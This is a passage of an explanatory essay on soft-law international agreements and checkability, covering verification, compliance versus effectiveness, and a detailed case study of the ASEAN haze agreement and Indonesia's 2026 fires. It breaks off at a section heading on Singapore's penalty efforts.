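# Can non-binding consensus agreements produce checkable commitments on dangerous technology?

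## What makes a commitment non-binding, and what makes it checkable?

A non-binding international agreement is a written promise between states that they do not intend to be legally enforceable. Diplomats also call it "politically binding", and lawyers often class it as "soft law". Governments have used such agreements to restrict sales of missile parts, let foreign officers inspect their troops and make banks scrutinize illicit money more closely. Since 2023, frontier AI companies, which train models at or near the highest level of capability, have made comparable promises about how they will test and guard their systems. For an outsider checking whether such a promise was kept, its wording and the evidence the state or company makes available matter more than its legal status.

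### Legal form and decision rule

The binding alternative is a treaty, which the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines as a written agreement between states under international law. A state that joins a treaty has a legal duty to observe its terms. If it breaks them, the other parties can claim reparations or take countermeasures, meaning retaliation that the law would otherwise forbid. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023), by Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, explains that non-binding agreements carry neither this duty nor these remedies. The three collected more than three thousand such agreements made by the US government. They add that the two kinds of agreement often operate alike, because much of international law also works through reciprocity and reputation.

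It can be hard to tell whether a text is binding. Some lawyers look at what the parties intended, others look at wording, subject and context, and states do not all use the same test. Bradley and colleagues give the example of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States regarded as non-binding and Iran insisted was binding. In the 1990s the United States also disagreed with Australia, Canada and Britain over defence memoranda, which it considered binding and they did not.

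Many of the bodies that make non-binding agreements decide by consensus. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which has 57 member states, defines consensus in its rules of procedure as "the absence of any objection expressed by a participating State". A decision can therefore pass without every member's active support, but any member can veto it by objecting.

The consensus rule is separate from legal form, and treaty-making has a similar requirement. States are bound only by treaties they accept, so negotiators need agreement from everyone or nearly everyone. Raustiala (2000) points out in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* that governments can therefore ensure they keep their promises by setting the standard low enough to meet.

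A weak agreement can still be legally binding. One example is the Southeast Asian agreement on smoke from land and forest fires, usually called the haze agreement (ASEAN, 2002). It is a treaty, in force since November 2003, and all ten signatories have joined it, Indonesia last, in January 2015. It defines a "Party" as a state that has "consented to be bound". But its only procedure for disputes is friendly consultation or negotiation, so the parties have a legal duty that no court is assigned to apply.

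Most regional fisheries conventions are also treaties, but the four groups through which states coordinate export controls on weapons and related technology are not based on treaties. In *The multilateral export control regimes*, Brockmann describes them as informal groups that make every decision by consensus and whose guidelines are only politically binding. Each member then writes the guidelines into its national law, so an exporter can be prosecuted under rules that its government had no legal duty to adopt.

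| Regime | Legal form | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| ASEAN haze agreement | Treaty | Consensus |
| Regional fisheries conventions | Mostly treaties | Varies: consensus in some, voting in others |
| UN General Assembly resolutions against large driftnets | Non-binding | Voting possible, but members adopted them by consensus |
| Export-control groups | Non-binding | Consensus |
| Vienna Document, on military openness in the OSCE area | Non-binding | Consensus |
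| Financial Action Task Force standards on money laundering | Non-binding | Consensus |
| Safety commitments of frontier AI companies | Non-binding | No common rule: each company decides for itself |

### Why a treaty can be vague and a pledge precise

In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) rate how legalized an agreement is on three scales. Obligation is how far a rule is legally binding, precision is how unambiguously it defines the conduct, and delegation is how much authority the parties give someone else to interpret and apply it. Any of the three can be high while the others are low. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an East-West accord on security and human rights, was explicitly not legally binding but was moderately precise. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding, but its drafters wrote most of its substance in general or merely encouraging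 language, and they needed a second treaty, the 1987 Montreal Protocol, to set precise rules.

Other scholars make the same separation using slightly different categories. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, distinguishes between whether an agreement is legally binding, how much it demands, and how it is monitored. In a 1999 talk that the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, summarised in *Commitment and Compliance*, the law professor Dinah Shelton used a two-by-two grid that included a box for "hortatory" law, which is binding in form but contains very weak obligations.

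In the haze agreement, for example, ASEAN members defined a "zero burning policy" as one that prohibits open burning "but may allow some forms of controlled burning". A photograph of a fire does not show a breach of such a policy, even in a country that has ratified the agreement, because the fire may be one of the permitted ones.

### Five questions about checking

In arms control, monitoring means collecting information about what the parties do. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, defines verification as the whole process of gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties are keeping the agreement. Others have little reason to trust a judgement that rests entirely on the promiser's own figures, so verification in the strict sense needs evidence that the promiser does not control.

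A panel of government experts, reporting through the United Nations (2007), listed what the detection of a breach depends on. The list includes the nature of the obligation, the precision of its language, the means of monitoring and the access that inspectors get. With the judging and the reporting added, the matter comes down to five questions:

1. What must the promiser do, and by when?
2. What trace does the act leave?
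3. Who besides the promiser can see the trace?
4. Who declares the result?
5. Does anyone publish the result?

A commitment is checkable when it is specific enough, and the evidence open enough, for someone else to tell whether its maker kept it. A commitment can be checkable without a good answer to all five questions. If the promised act is clear and anyone can see the evidence it leaves, outsiders can tell whether the commitment was kept without an official judge. If only inspectors can see that evidence, everyone else depends on what the inspectors declare and publish.

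In an invented example, two neighbouring governments make promises about fires that farmers set to clear land. One promises to "reduce harmful burning", and the other promises "no burning on listed plots after 1 June, shown by satellite".

The wording of the first gives a checker almost nothing to measure against. It sets no baseline, amount or deadline, and doesn't say who decides which burning is harmful. The second names an act, a set of places and a date, but it has no end date and doesn't settle whether peat smouldering underground counts, or a fire that spreads from a neighbouring field.

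Both promises concern fires, which leave the same heat, smoke and scorched ground whichever government made the promise. A fresh scar on a listed plot in July is nearly decisive evidence that the second government broke its promise. But the same scar doesn't show whether the first government has reduced harmful burning, because harm isn't visible in the picture and one fire is not a trend. The United Nations panel encountered this problem with dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A violation involving such goods may be impossible to detect, or impossible to confirm as illicit.

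Negotiators can also add ways to detect violations that would otherwise leave no trace. UNIDIR describes tagging, in which each permitted weapon gets a unique tag. Inspectors then don't have to count the whole arsenal, because any untagged weapon they find is a violation.

Satellites let outsiders check a commitment without permission from the state below, which surveillance aircraft need. UNIDIR noted as early as 2003 that companies were selling satellite images with a resolution finer than one metre. But satellites are poor at finding underground sites or small-scale activity inside large buildings, and states can hide work by doing it at night. Open fields are about the easiest sites to check, but an outsider still needs a list of the plots and their boundaries. If a government keeps that list secret, only the government can check whether it has kept its promise, however precise the promise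 is. A government's own records may also be unreliable. Raustiala cites evidence that the Soviet Union systematically falsified its whale catch figures to appear within its quota.

Neither invented promise specifies who decides whether it has been kept. The phrase "shown by satellite" settles what kind of evidence counts but not who interprets it, which will matter as soon as a government attributes what the satellite shows to lightning. States tend to keep the power to judge compliance for themselves. The United Nations panel accepted that international bodies may have a mandate to verify, but gave member states the final responsibility for assessing compliance.

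Checking a commitment is also separate from publishing the results. The parties may keep all or part of an inspection report confidential to protect commercial or national security information. Members can then check one another, but the public has to take their word for it. Anyone who has the list and the images can publish a finding about the fires, but nobody can do the same for a commitment to "reduce harmful burning" unless the government first publishes a baseline and a definition.

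The sixth question is what consequences follow a breach. This affects whether parties will keep a promise, and it should be kept separate from the other five questions. The second government could burn every listed plot in full view and face no penalty, but its promise would still be checkable, and everyone would know that the government had broken it. UNIDIR concedes that verification can do little to deter a party that does not mind getting caught, and the United Nations panel thought that deterrence requires "clear and assured consequences". In practice, consequences and checkability affect each other. Exposure can itself harm a violator, for instance by damaging its reputation, and a heavy penalty gives a violator more reason to hide any trace of the breach.

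### Keeping a promise and changing something

Compliance is behaviour that matches the commitment, for whatever reason. Effectiveness is the change the agreement caused, in behaviour or in the underlying problem. Raustiala prefers to measure behaviour, because many other things affect whether a problem gets better.

Suppose three towns on a lake each agree to discharge no more than 100 tonnes of waste a year. Ashby already discharges 80 tonnes and continues to do so. Brook discharges 200, but its main factory goes bankrupt for unrelated reasons and the figure drops to 60. Cole discharges 300 and would have stayed there, but because of the agreement it builds a treatment plant and gets down to 120. Ashby and Brook have complied and Cole has not, even though the agreement's only effect was to cut Cole's discharge by 180 tonnes a year.

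States can comply with a commitment without doing anything to meet it. Raustiala writes that for most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch, so compliance looked nearly perfect and behaviour hardly changed. Economic collapse brought the former Soviet states into line with many environmental treaties they had made no effort to implement. The choice of baseline year can also let a state count reductions that have already happened. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* gives the example of the Kyoto Protocol, which measured greenhouse gas cuts against 1990 levels and so let Russia count reductions that its economic decline had already caused.

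Cole's counterpart is Los Angeles under the US Clean Air Act. The city exceeded the federal ozone limit on as many as 180 days a year in the late 1980s and, by the official estimate, on fewer than 60 days in 1999. It was still in breach, but its air was much cleaner, and Raustiala thinks the law was partly responsible.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) define the "depth" of an agreement as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The depth is zero for Ashby and 200 tonnes for Cole. Downs and his co-authors compare a high compliance rate to a school orchestra making few mistakes, which may just mean that the piece was easy.

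Depth is difficult to establish because nobody can observe what a state would have done without the commitment. Analysts have to estimate it from the situation at signing, the earlier trend, or a comparable place that never had the rule. In the invented fire agreement, a satellite can confirm that no listed plot burned after 1 June, but it cannot show whether the agreement prevented any fires, because the plots may all have been swamp that no farmer meant to clear.

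## Are non-binding promises kept less often than treaties?

Nobody knows how often states keep either kind of promise. The international lawyer Louis Henkin wrote, in an often-repeated line, that almost all nations observe almost all of their obligations almost all of the time. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, knew of no one who had supplied evidence for this and doubted that it would be easy to get. They asked how a statistician should weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its respect for the borders of Turkey and Jordan. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, argues that a compliance rate needs a denominator and nobody can say what it would be. Court rulings are easier to count, but governments that submit to a court tend to be already willing to concede.

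Researchers have a theory of when a state benefits from breaking a promise, and a modest number of comparisons between treaties and non-binding promises, most of them case studies. The comparisons don't show that states keep treaties more often, but they do suggest that non-binding promises work best when governments regularly review one another's performance.

### When cheating pays

The theory starts with a state that weighs costs and benefits. Breaking the promise gains it an amount g. The chance that others detect the breach is q, and L is the loss that follows detection, which may include retaliation, withdrawn aid or a damaged reputation. On average a breach costs the state q times L, so it keeps its promise as long as

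g ≤ q × L

Suppose a state gains 10 by cheating, has a one in five chance of being detected, and loses 30 if it is. Its expected loss is 0.2 × 30 = 6, which is less than the gain, so it does better to cheat. If better monitoring raises the chance of detection to one in two, the expected loss becomes 15 and the state does better to keep its word. Doubling the loss to 60 while detection stays at one in five also makes cheating a net loss, though by a smaller margin, because the expected loss is then 12. The state breaks even at a detection rate of one in three when the loss is 30, and at a loss of 50 when the detection rate is one in five.

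Legal form mainly affects L, the loss a state suffers from a breach. In *International Soft Law*, Guzman and Meyer (2010) regard the greater loss from breaching a treaty as the key difference between treaties and non-binding agreements. Verification mainly affects q, the chance of detection, which therefore depends on the answers to the five questions about checking. The depth of the promise affects g, the gain from cheating, since a state that has promised little saves little by cheating. These are only tendencies. A treaty can also raise q if negotiators write inspections into it, and L can be high without a treaty, as the money-laundering standards show.

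Because q and L are multiplied, a large value of one has no effect if the other is zero. Both were low under the Washington Naval Treaty, the binding 1920s agreement that limited the size of warships. Downs and colleagues report that Japan's cruiser Atago and Italy's Gorizia each exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. According to Robert Kaufman, whose study they cite, the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics held it back from responding to those it knew about.

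Compliance can change greatly while legal form stays the same, as the rules on oil pollution from tankers show. From 1954, treaties limited the oil that crews could discharge at sea during routine operations such as tank cleaning. Hardly anyone could observe discharges on the high seas, and they ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. In 1978 governments switched to regulating equipment, requiring new tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks so that it would not mix with oil. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks cost owners more than the old rules had.

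Researchers disagree about why the new rule worked better. Downs and colleagues stress that port authorities could now detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Raustiala notes that ports rarely used this power. He gives more weight to shipbuilders and to classification societies, the private bodies that certify ships, because owners could not insure a tanker that failed to get its classification. Owners also had to decide only once, when ordering the ship, and could not remove the tanks afterwards. The new rule changed detection, penalties and the opportunity to cheat all at once, so researchers can't tell from this case which mattered most. But both rules were legally binding, so the improvement can't be explained by a difference in legal status.

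The inequality describes deliberate cheating, but states also break promises for other reasons. A government without the money or staff to do what it promised will fail however large L is. Officials may breach a vague clause because they misread it. A state may also start on time but miss the deadline, because a new law can take years to change what factories and farmers do. A bigger penalty would not prevent these failures and would add to the damage.

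We also cannot infer g and L from a government's behaviour. Downs and colleagues concede that states' utilities are very hard to observe. Chayes and Chayes go further, arguing that no calculation can show, without circularity, that a state kept a treaty only because doing so was to its advantage. The numbers above show only which way a change in monitoring or penalties pushes.

### Are most breaches deliberate?

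Scholars have disagreed since the 1990s about how much those omissions matter. Chayes and Chayes think that states rarely violate a treaty on purpose. They argue that weighing the pros and cons each time would take a lot of work, so civil servants follow the established rule. States also help shape the treaties they join and can stay out of those that don't suit them, and their officials feel some obligation to obey the law. Chayes and Chayes cite a survey of two hundred years of US foreign relations by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who found only forty interesting cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply.

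They trace most apparent breaches to ambiguous wording, lack of capacity, and the time that social and economic change takes. They compare these causes to defences in a trial, because if the other parties accept the excuse, there has strictly been no violation. Their remedies are therefore better ways of settling disputes over meaning, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing. They give sanctions low priority because sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use.

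Downs and colleagues named this position the "managerial" school. They accept that compliance is high and punishment is rare, but object that most of the treaties were shallow. If g is close to zero, a state will keep its promise with almost no monitoring or penalty, so we can't infer from its good record whether it would keep a promise that hurt its interests.

SALT II, the 1979 arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, shows how a promise kept without legal force can look more demanding than it was. The United States never ratified the treaty, but Guzman and Meyer recount that President Reagan promised to observe its limits as long as the Soviet Union did, and both sides put them into practice for several years. The text required cuts in launchers and bombers, but Downs and colleagues calculate that it let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. They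 also quote an arms-control scholar who found its limits remarkably compatible with what both sides were already planning.

They also use a model of tariffs to show why deeper promises need more enforcement. Two states would each charge a 100 percent tariff if they did not cooperate. They agree to a cut, and if either cheats, the other returns to high tariffs for a fixed number of periods. A 5 percent cut holds if the punishment lasts two periods. Longer punishments support deeper cuts, but even a permanent one cannot support a cut of more than 37.19 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumed utilities and interest rate. In general, as cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal.

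The history of trade rules fits this pattern. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade treaty, either party to a dispute could block the panel's report, and sanctions followed only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where a panel's report would pass unless every member agreed to reject it. By contrast, to reach consensus on a plan to clean up the Mediterranean, governments removed any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution increased.

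This objection is hard to answer with compliance figures, but it is also hard to test. The treaties that ended the Cold War arms race required deep cuts but had no enforcement provisions. Downs and his co-authors admit that these are awkward for their theory, then suggest that the treaties may be shallower than they look, because the Soviet system that would have built the weapons had disappeared. That may be true, but if analysts can lower their estimate of a treaty's depth whenever states comply without enforcement, no case could count against the theory.

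In 1995 Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine reported their own failure to comply with the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. The committee that handled the cases could not impose penalties itself, so it worked out compliance plans with each country and took expert advice, much as the managerial school would recommend. However, the Global Environment Facility, an international fund that was paying for part of the work, withheld money for new projects until the committee had approved the plans. By 1998 all five countries were moving towards full compliance. Raustiala thinks the fund's decision was critical, and that the episode is consistent with either theory. The countries could not have managed without help, and the threat of losing it gave them a reason to cooperate.

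### Why states choose one form or the other

A comparison of treaties with non-binding promises has to consider why each promise took the form it did. In 2005, Raustiala separated three features of agreements that correspond roughly to the terms of the inequality: legal form to L, substance to g, and the structure for review to q. In 2002, for example, the United States and Russia signed a binding treaty on nuclear weapons that, by the White House's own account, codified reductions the two presidents had already announced, so the treaty may have raised L without changing the promised cuts.

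Guzman and Meyer offer four reasons why states use soft law. One is that states sometimes only need a common rule, such as a technical standard, and nobody gains by departing from it once the others have adopted it. Another is that they sometimes expect the rule to go out of date and want one state or a small group to be able to change it without a formal renegotiation. A third is that they may set up a tribunal or organisation whose interpretations influence all parties to a treaty, including states that would have refused those interpretations in a negotiation. This lets governments avoid needing everyone's consent.

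The remaining reason, called loss avoidance, concerns L, the loss a state suffers when others detect its breach. A private firm that breaks a contract pays damages to the other firm, but nobody gains what a state loses in reputation, and retaliation also harms the state that carries it out. Suppose that a failed budget forces a breach one year in five, whatever the penalty, and that others detect one breach in five. The state then loses an average of 1.2 a year if L is 30 and 2.4 if L is 60, and nobody gains the difference. States that expect many unavoidable breaches may therefore accept a few more deliberate ones in return for a smaller L.

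Legal form also affects what states are willing to promise and whether they join. Governments may set binding targets low to be sure of meeting them, but Raustiala found that in several environmental negotiations they accepted clearer and more ambitious targets in non-binding form. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change is a treaty, but negotiators left each country's emissions target non-binding, largely because the US government could not accept anything that needed Senate approval. Lawrence and Wong (2017) criticise that choice in *Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement*, but they think the United States would very likely have stayed out of an agreement with binding targets.

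Comparing compliance rates for treaties and non-binding declarations raises a selection problem, because states choose which promises to put in each. For example, states might keep nine of ten easy promises and five of ten hard ones, regardless of legal form. If they put the easy promises into treaties and the hard ones into declarations, treaties will show 90 percent compliance and declarations 50 percent, even though legal form made no difference. If they do the opposite, declarations will look better. A fair comparison needs promises of similar difficulty made by similar states, and such pairs are rare.

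### What the comparisons found

The closest thing to such a pair comes from *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (1998), the product of a project led by David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff. Its fourteen case studies examine how governments put environmental agreements into practice. One covers pollution of the North Sea, which the surrounding states had tried to reduce through both binding agreements and non-binding declarations by their ministers.

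Raustiala reports that the declarations were far more ambitious. Ministers promised percentage cuts in major pollutants, which reviewers could easily compare with the results, and he judges the declarations "fairly effective". Governments later put some of the same commitments into binding form. This matters when counting compliance, because such treaties contain promises that states have already had a chance to try out.

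The North Sea comparison is one of the few that hold the sea and most of the states constant, but it doesn't control for review. The declarations came with scientific assessments, regular collective reviews and the attention of ministers, and Raustiala thinks non-binding commitments work best with such support. He also suspects that they suit liberal democracies, which are used to outside scrutiny. The case is therefore evidence for combining a clear target with regular review, and weaker evidence of what either ministers or a treaty could achieve without them.

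Britain and Norway could both comply with the same promise on nutrient pollution, but complying required much more of Norway. According to a footnote in Victor (1997), *Compliance with Environmental Treaties*, the costly rules covered only discharges into "sensitive ecological areas". Britain declared that its North Sea coast had none, while Norway's parliament declared that the country's entire coast qualified.

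Another case in the project concerned nitrogen oxides, which contribute to acid rain. A binding protocol of 1988 required states to freeze their emissions, while a smaller group made a non-binding promise to cut theirs by 30 percent. Raustiala concludes that the group cut emissions more than it probably would have without the extra promise. But these states had chosen the harder target, so they may already have been keener to cut. Victor notes that Norway joined under pressure from its Nordic neighbours, which were especially vulnerable to acid rain. Norway's promise was therefore less of a free choice, but the pressure, rather than the declaration, may have produced some of the effort.

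Raustiala calls this evidence suggestive and "not robust", because every conclusion depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. Victor found too little data for a firm judgment about the effect of a voluntary system that let countries refuse imports of hazardous chemicals. He added that the binding version then under negotiation was about to repeat the mistake of collecting too little of it. He also noted that researchers had not yet tested the common assumption that governments write treaties into national law more readily than non-binding agreements.

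Dinah Shelton's *Commitment and Compliance* (2000), a collection of studies by different scholars, examines non-binding promises more broadly, including the OSCE's human rights and security commitments and the international effort against money laundering. This range is useful because a mechanism that appears in both human rights and banking probably doesn't depend on the peculiarities of either. But the book covers non-binding norms that scholars already considered important, so its cases can show that states sometimes take such norms seriously, but not how often the many forgotten declarations failed.

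The World Health Organization's voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad aims, among other things, to discourage rich countries from draining poorer ones of doctors and nurses. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports that, four years after the code's adoption, most of the informed people questioned in four high-income countries said it had led to no significant change in policy or regulation. An earlier round, eleven months after adoption, had produced similar answers. Interviews can miss gradual influence, and the study did not compare the code with a treaty on the same subject. Even so, the findings suggest that the North Sea ministers were not typical.

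Lawrence and Wong call the studies comparing binding with non-binding obligations, taken together, "equivocal", though precise obligations do tend to go with higher compliance. They favour binding obligations, pointing to the ozone, trade and arms-control treaties, but acknowledge that binding and precise obligations also tend to come with effective procedures for dealing with breaches. They add that treaties worked in those fields when states had a strong political will to change. Legal form is therefore one of several possible explanations for these treaties' success.

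The largest body of quantitative evidence covers only treaties. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews 224 studies and statistically combines the results of the 82 better ones. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not, though the researchers concluded that enforcement mechanisms might improve them.

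This finding seriously weakens the idea that a treaty is the safe choice. It doesn't show that non-binding agreements do better, since the synthesis included none, and it measured effects rather than compliance. A treaty can have no effect even when every party complies. Selection is also a problem, because governments may accept enforcement mainly where they already expect to keep their promises, as exporters who all gain from open markets might. Enforcement would then partly indicate that a treaty was going to work anyway. Downs and his co-authors would expect the opposite bias, because states would add enforcement where the temptation to cheat is greatest, making its benefits look smaller than they are.

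Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, nevertheless advise policymakers to consider enforcement mechanisms outside trade and finance. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a plan for a systematic review of the same kind of evidence, lists "naming and shaming" as an enforcement mechanism alongside legal penalties. Campaigners can name and shame without a treaty. Victor observed that when Greenpeace confronted commercial whalers and ships dumping waste in the North Sea, it was often enforcing an informal norm where no treaty had been formally violated.

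## Why did satellite monitoring not make the ASEAN haze agreement work?

Large open fires are easy to see from space, so the haze agreement should be one of the easier promises to check, and in 2026 outsiders did check it. Indonesia's government announced that 202,000 hectares had burned by the end of July and had published no newer total by mid-October, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Indonesia fires ‘have burned nearly 2 mln hectares’*. Using satellite images, David Gaveau, founder of the monitoring site Nusantara Atlas, had counted 1,916,588 burned hectares by the end of September. The count had reached 2.88 million by 11 November, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesia fires burned through nearly 2.9 million ha* (2026). Nusantara Atlas considers its figures low, partly because smoke hid some of the burned ground.

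Outsiders could therefore measure the damage more accurately than the government reported it. But a national total doesn't show which fires broke a rule or who lit them. The treaty contains few duties that anyone could check against such a total, and governments and companies control the land maps and business records that link fires to companies.

### From a plan to a treaty

ASEAN's first promises on haze were non-binding. A 1995 cooperation plan called for procedures to prevent fires and reduce their smoke. After severe fires in 1997, members added a Regional Haze Action Plan, under which Malaysia led prevention, Singapore led monitoring and Indonesia led firefighting. A later ASEAN programme called for members to carry out the 1995 plan fully by 2001. In June 2002, members signed the treaty, whose preamble describes them as "determined to give effect to" the 1997 plan.

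The treaty needed six ratifications and reached that number in 2003 without Indonesia, where most of the fires burn. Indonesia's parliament approved it only in September 2014, and the country's obligations began on 21 March 2015, according to the entry *ASEAN Agreement on Transboundary Haze Pollution* in ECOLEX, a database of environmental law. The treaty therefore bound countries downwind of the smoke for more than eleven years before it bound Indonesia.

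The North Sea states had moved percentage targets from their declarations into law. The haze treaty gave the earlier plans legal force without adding any limit on hotspots, burned area or smoke. Its main duties vary a good deal in what they would let an outsider check:

| Article | Duty | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Respond promptly when an affected state asks for information or consultation | Whether a reply came, if either government discloses it |
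| 7 | Designate a national monitoring centre | Whether the centre exists |
| 7 | Start immediate action to control or put out fires | Very little, since almost any action would count |
| 8 | Send fire and haze data to a regional centre at agreed intervals | Whether the data arrived, if the centre discloses it |
| 9 | Take measures to promote zero burning and prevent land clearing with fire | Whether a law or programme exists |
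| 12 | Decide promptly whether to accept an offer of help | Whether an answer came; a refusal also complies |
| 25 | Report on measures taken | Whether the government filed a report |

The agreement's most definite duties are to set up offices and pass on information. The duties that deal most directly with the fires only require governments to take measures, and a government can fulfil them with measures that don't work. Clearing land by burning is already illegal in Indonesia, but people still do it because it costs less than removing trees with excavators, as Hamzah and Begum explain in *NEA issues legal notices under haze law to 10 Singapore-based companies* (2026).

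The treaty also makes an exception for controlled burning, which ASEAN members defined as burning that is regulated by national rules and causes neither fire outbreaks nor haze across a border. Whether a fire was allowed therefore depends partly on where its smoke went, so a checker has to trace the smoke before calling the fire a breach. The treaty sets no air-quality threshold at which smoke counts as "haze pollution".

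If two members disagree about any of this, Article 27 provides only for friendly talks, with no deadline and no next step if the talks fail. Singapore could accuse Indonesia of neglecting Article 9, and Indonesia could go on denying it. Members could add stricter rules, but only by consensus, so the accused government would have a veto. Kittijarot argues in *The Assessment of the ASEAN Agreement on Transboundary Haze Pollution* that this reliance on consultation and consensus made the treaty ineffective.

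Other governments also need Indonesia's consent to help put out the fires. In October 2026 Jakarta declined Singapore's offer of firefighting assistance, according to CNA's *Singapore to push for stronger action against haze as 2027 ASEAN chair* (2026). The refusal did not breach the agreement, because Article 12 lets a party decline such offers.

### From a hotspot to a defendant

Holding someone responsible for haze requires tracing a warm patch on a satellite image to a person or company and taking them to court. The early steps work fairly well.

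A hotspot is a point where a satellite's sensor records unusual heat. The sensor can miss fires under cloud or thick smoke, or smouldering below ground in peat, so analysts also map the burn scars afterwards. The ASEAN Specialised Meteorological Centre, hosted by Singapore's weather service, combines hotspots with wind and smoke observations to work out where the smoke is going, and issues regional alerts. In October 2026 the southern ASEAN region was at Level 3, the highest alert, according to EconoTimes' *Nusantara Atlas Puts Indonesia's Burned Area at 1.9 Million Hectares* (2026).

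Governments also had warning. In June, a Singapore think tank issued a rare "code red", forecasting a risk of severe haze in August and September, as Tanamal reported in *High transboundary haze risk puts Indonesian policy to test* (2026). The haze came and lasted into October.

The next step requires a map of concessions, the areas that a government licenses companies to use for products such as palm oil and pulpwood. For some fires, Singapore's National Environment Agency completed this step. It traced part of the haze of 8 and 9 October to the land of seven companies in Sumatra and had sent them legal notices by 16 October (Ng, 2026, *NEA has sent legal notices to 7 companies under haze law*). Environmental groups have also matched fires to plantations, using concession maps they collected themselves.

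Such maps may be out of date, and governments have argued for years about sharing the official ones. In 2013 ASEAN leaders adopted a monitoring system, built by Singapore, that was supposed to combine satellite images with concession maps shared between governments. Indonesia then withheld its maps, citing domestic law. Some of its concession boundaries also overlap or are disputed, so sharing official maps could cause new disagreements as well as resolve existing ones.

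Access became harder still during the 2026 fires, when Indonesia's forestry ministry barred people from retrieving information from its mapping platform without written approval, according to a Jakarta Post report cited in *Why is it difficult to identify companies linked to fires?* (Begum, 2026). The ministry also threatened criminal charges over unauthorised use of its geographical data. Belgis Habiba of Greenpeace Indonesia told Begum that the government had never fully disclosed information on fires by companies, and that its data usually showed only provinces or districts. The treaty gives neighbouring countries little help, because Article 4, read literally, requires Indonesia only to respond promptly to a request for a map, which it could do by promptly refusing.

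The hardest step is identifying who lit a fire, and even a perfect map of burned land wouldn't show that. Monitoring fishing vessels is easier in this respect because a tracked vessel broadcasts its identity. Suppose a satellite records heat just outside a plantation on Monday and inside it on Tuesday. The company may have burned its own land, a neighbouring farmer's fire may have spread, or someone may have lit a second fire. More frequent images would help locate where the fire started, but they wouldn't show who ordered it.

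Investigators also have to find out who controls the company. Grace Fu, Singapore's environment minister, said that besides proof of a fire, her officials need to know who owns or controls the land, how the companies are related, and what they did to prevent and fight the fire. Ang reported in *S’pore aims to tighten haze law amid hurdles in gathering evidence* (2026) that much of this information is held abroad and is hard to verify even when a company provides it. Not all of the information is in Indonesia. At least six of the first ten Indonesian firms to receive notices in 2026 had links to Singapore, and Indonesian politicians argued publicly with their neighbours over foreign businesses' role in the fires.

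The last step is prosecution, and only Indonesian authorities can search the land, question workers and bring charges in Indonesian courts. The government has sometimes taken companies to court but has won little. It sued Bumi Mekar Hijau, a pulpwood company, for about 7.8 trillion rupiah over fires in 2014. A district court dismissed the claim, and in 2016 an appeal court awarded about 1 percent of it. Singapore sent the same company notices in 2015 and again in 2026.

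### Did the fires decline?

The 2015 fires were the treaty's first major test after Indonesia joined. About 2.6 million hectares burned, and the World Bank put the economic loss to Indonesia at about US$16 billion. Shannon Koplitz of Harvard University and her colleagues estimated that the smoke caused 100,300 early deaths in Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore. They modeled how much smoke people breathed and how dangerous it was rather than counting recorded deaths, so their estimate is much less certain than the figure for burned area.

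For several years afterwards, the situation seemed to improve. Indonesia's official figures show about 1.6 million hectares burned in 2019 and 1.2 million in 2023, both dry years, and fewer than 400,000 in each of the wetter years from 2020 to 2022. Then 2.88 million hectares burned in 2026. Nusantara Atlas and the government map fires differently, so we can't tell from their figures whether 2026 was worse than 2015. But Nusantara Atlas's total for January to September 2026 was 38 percent above its figure for the same months of 2019. In October, Singapore's air was unhealthy for at least twelve days in a row, the longest stretch since 2015, when one lasted fifteen days.

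Indonesia had taken serious measures of its own. In 2016 it set up an agency to restore about two million hectares of damaged peatland. Companies drain peat by cutting canals through it, and the dried peat can burn underground for weeks, so restoration mostly means blocking the canals to let the water rise. In 2019 the government made permanent a freeze on new licences in primary forest and peatland. However, licences issued before the freeze remained in force, and outsiders need the missing concession maps to check whether companies restored the peat they said they would.

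Rainfall explains the swings between wet and dry years better than any policy does, so it is fairer to compare only dry years. The burned area fell between the dry years of 2015 and 2023, which could reflect the peat and licensing measures, but the 2015 drought was also unusually severe. In 2026 a strong El Niño returned, the Pacific warming that often brings drought to Indonesia, and the burned area rose to roughly the 2015 level. This suggests that much of the earlier decline was due to weather. More might have burned without the restoration, so the rise doesn't show that it failed.

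The case for crediting the agreement is the weakest. Indonesia adopted its main measures after the 2015 disaster, through its own national rules, and no article of the treaty required those particular steps. Membership may have added some diplomatic pressure, but Indonesia joined in the same year as the disaster, so their effects are almost impossible to separate.

### Singapore's attempt to add a penalty

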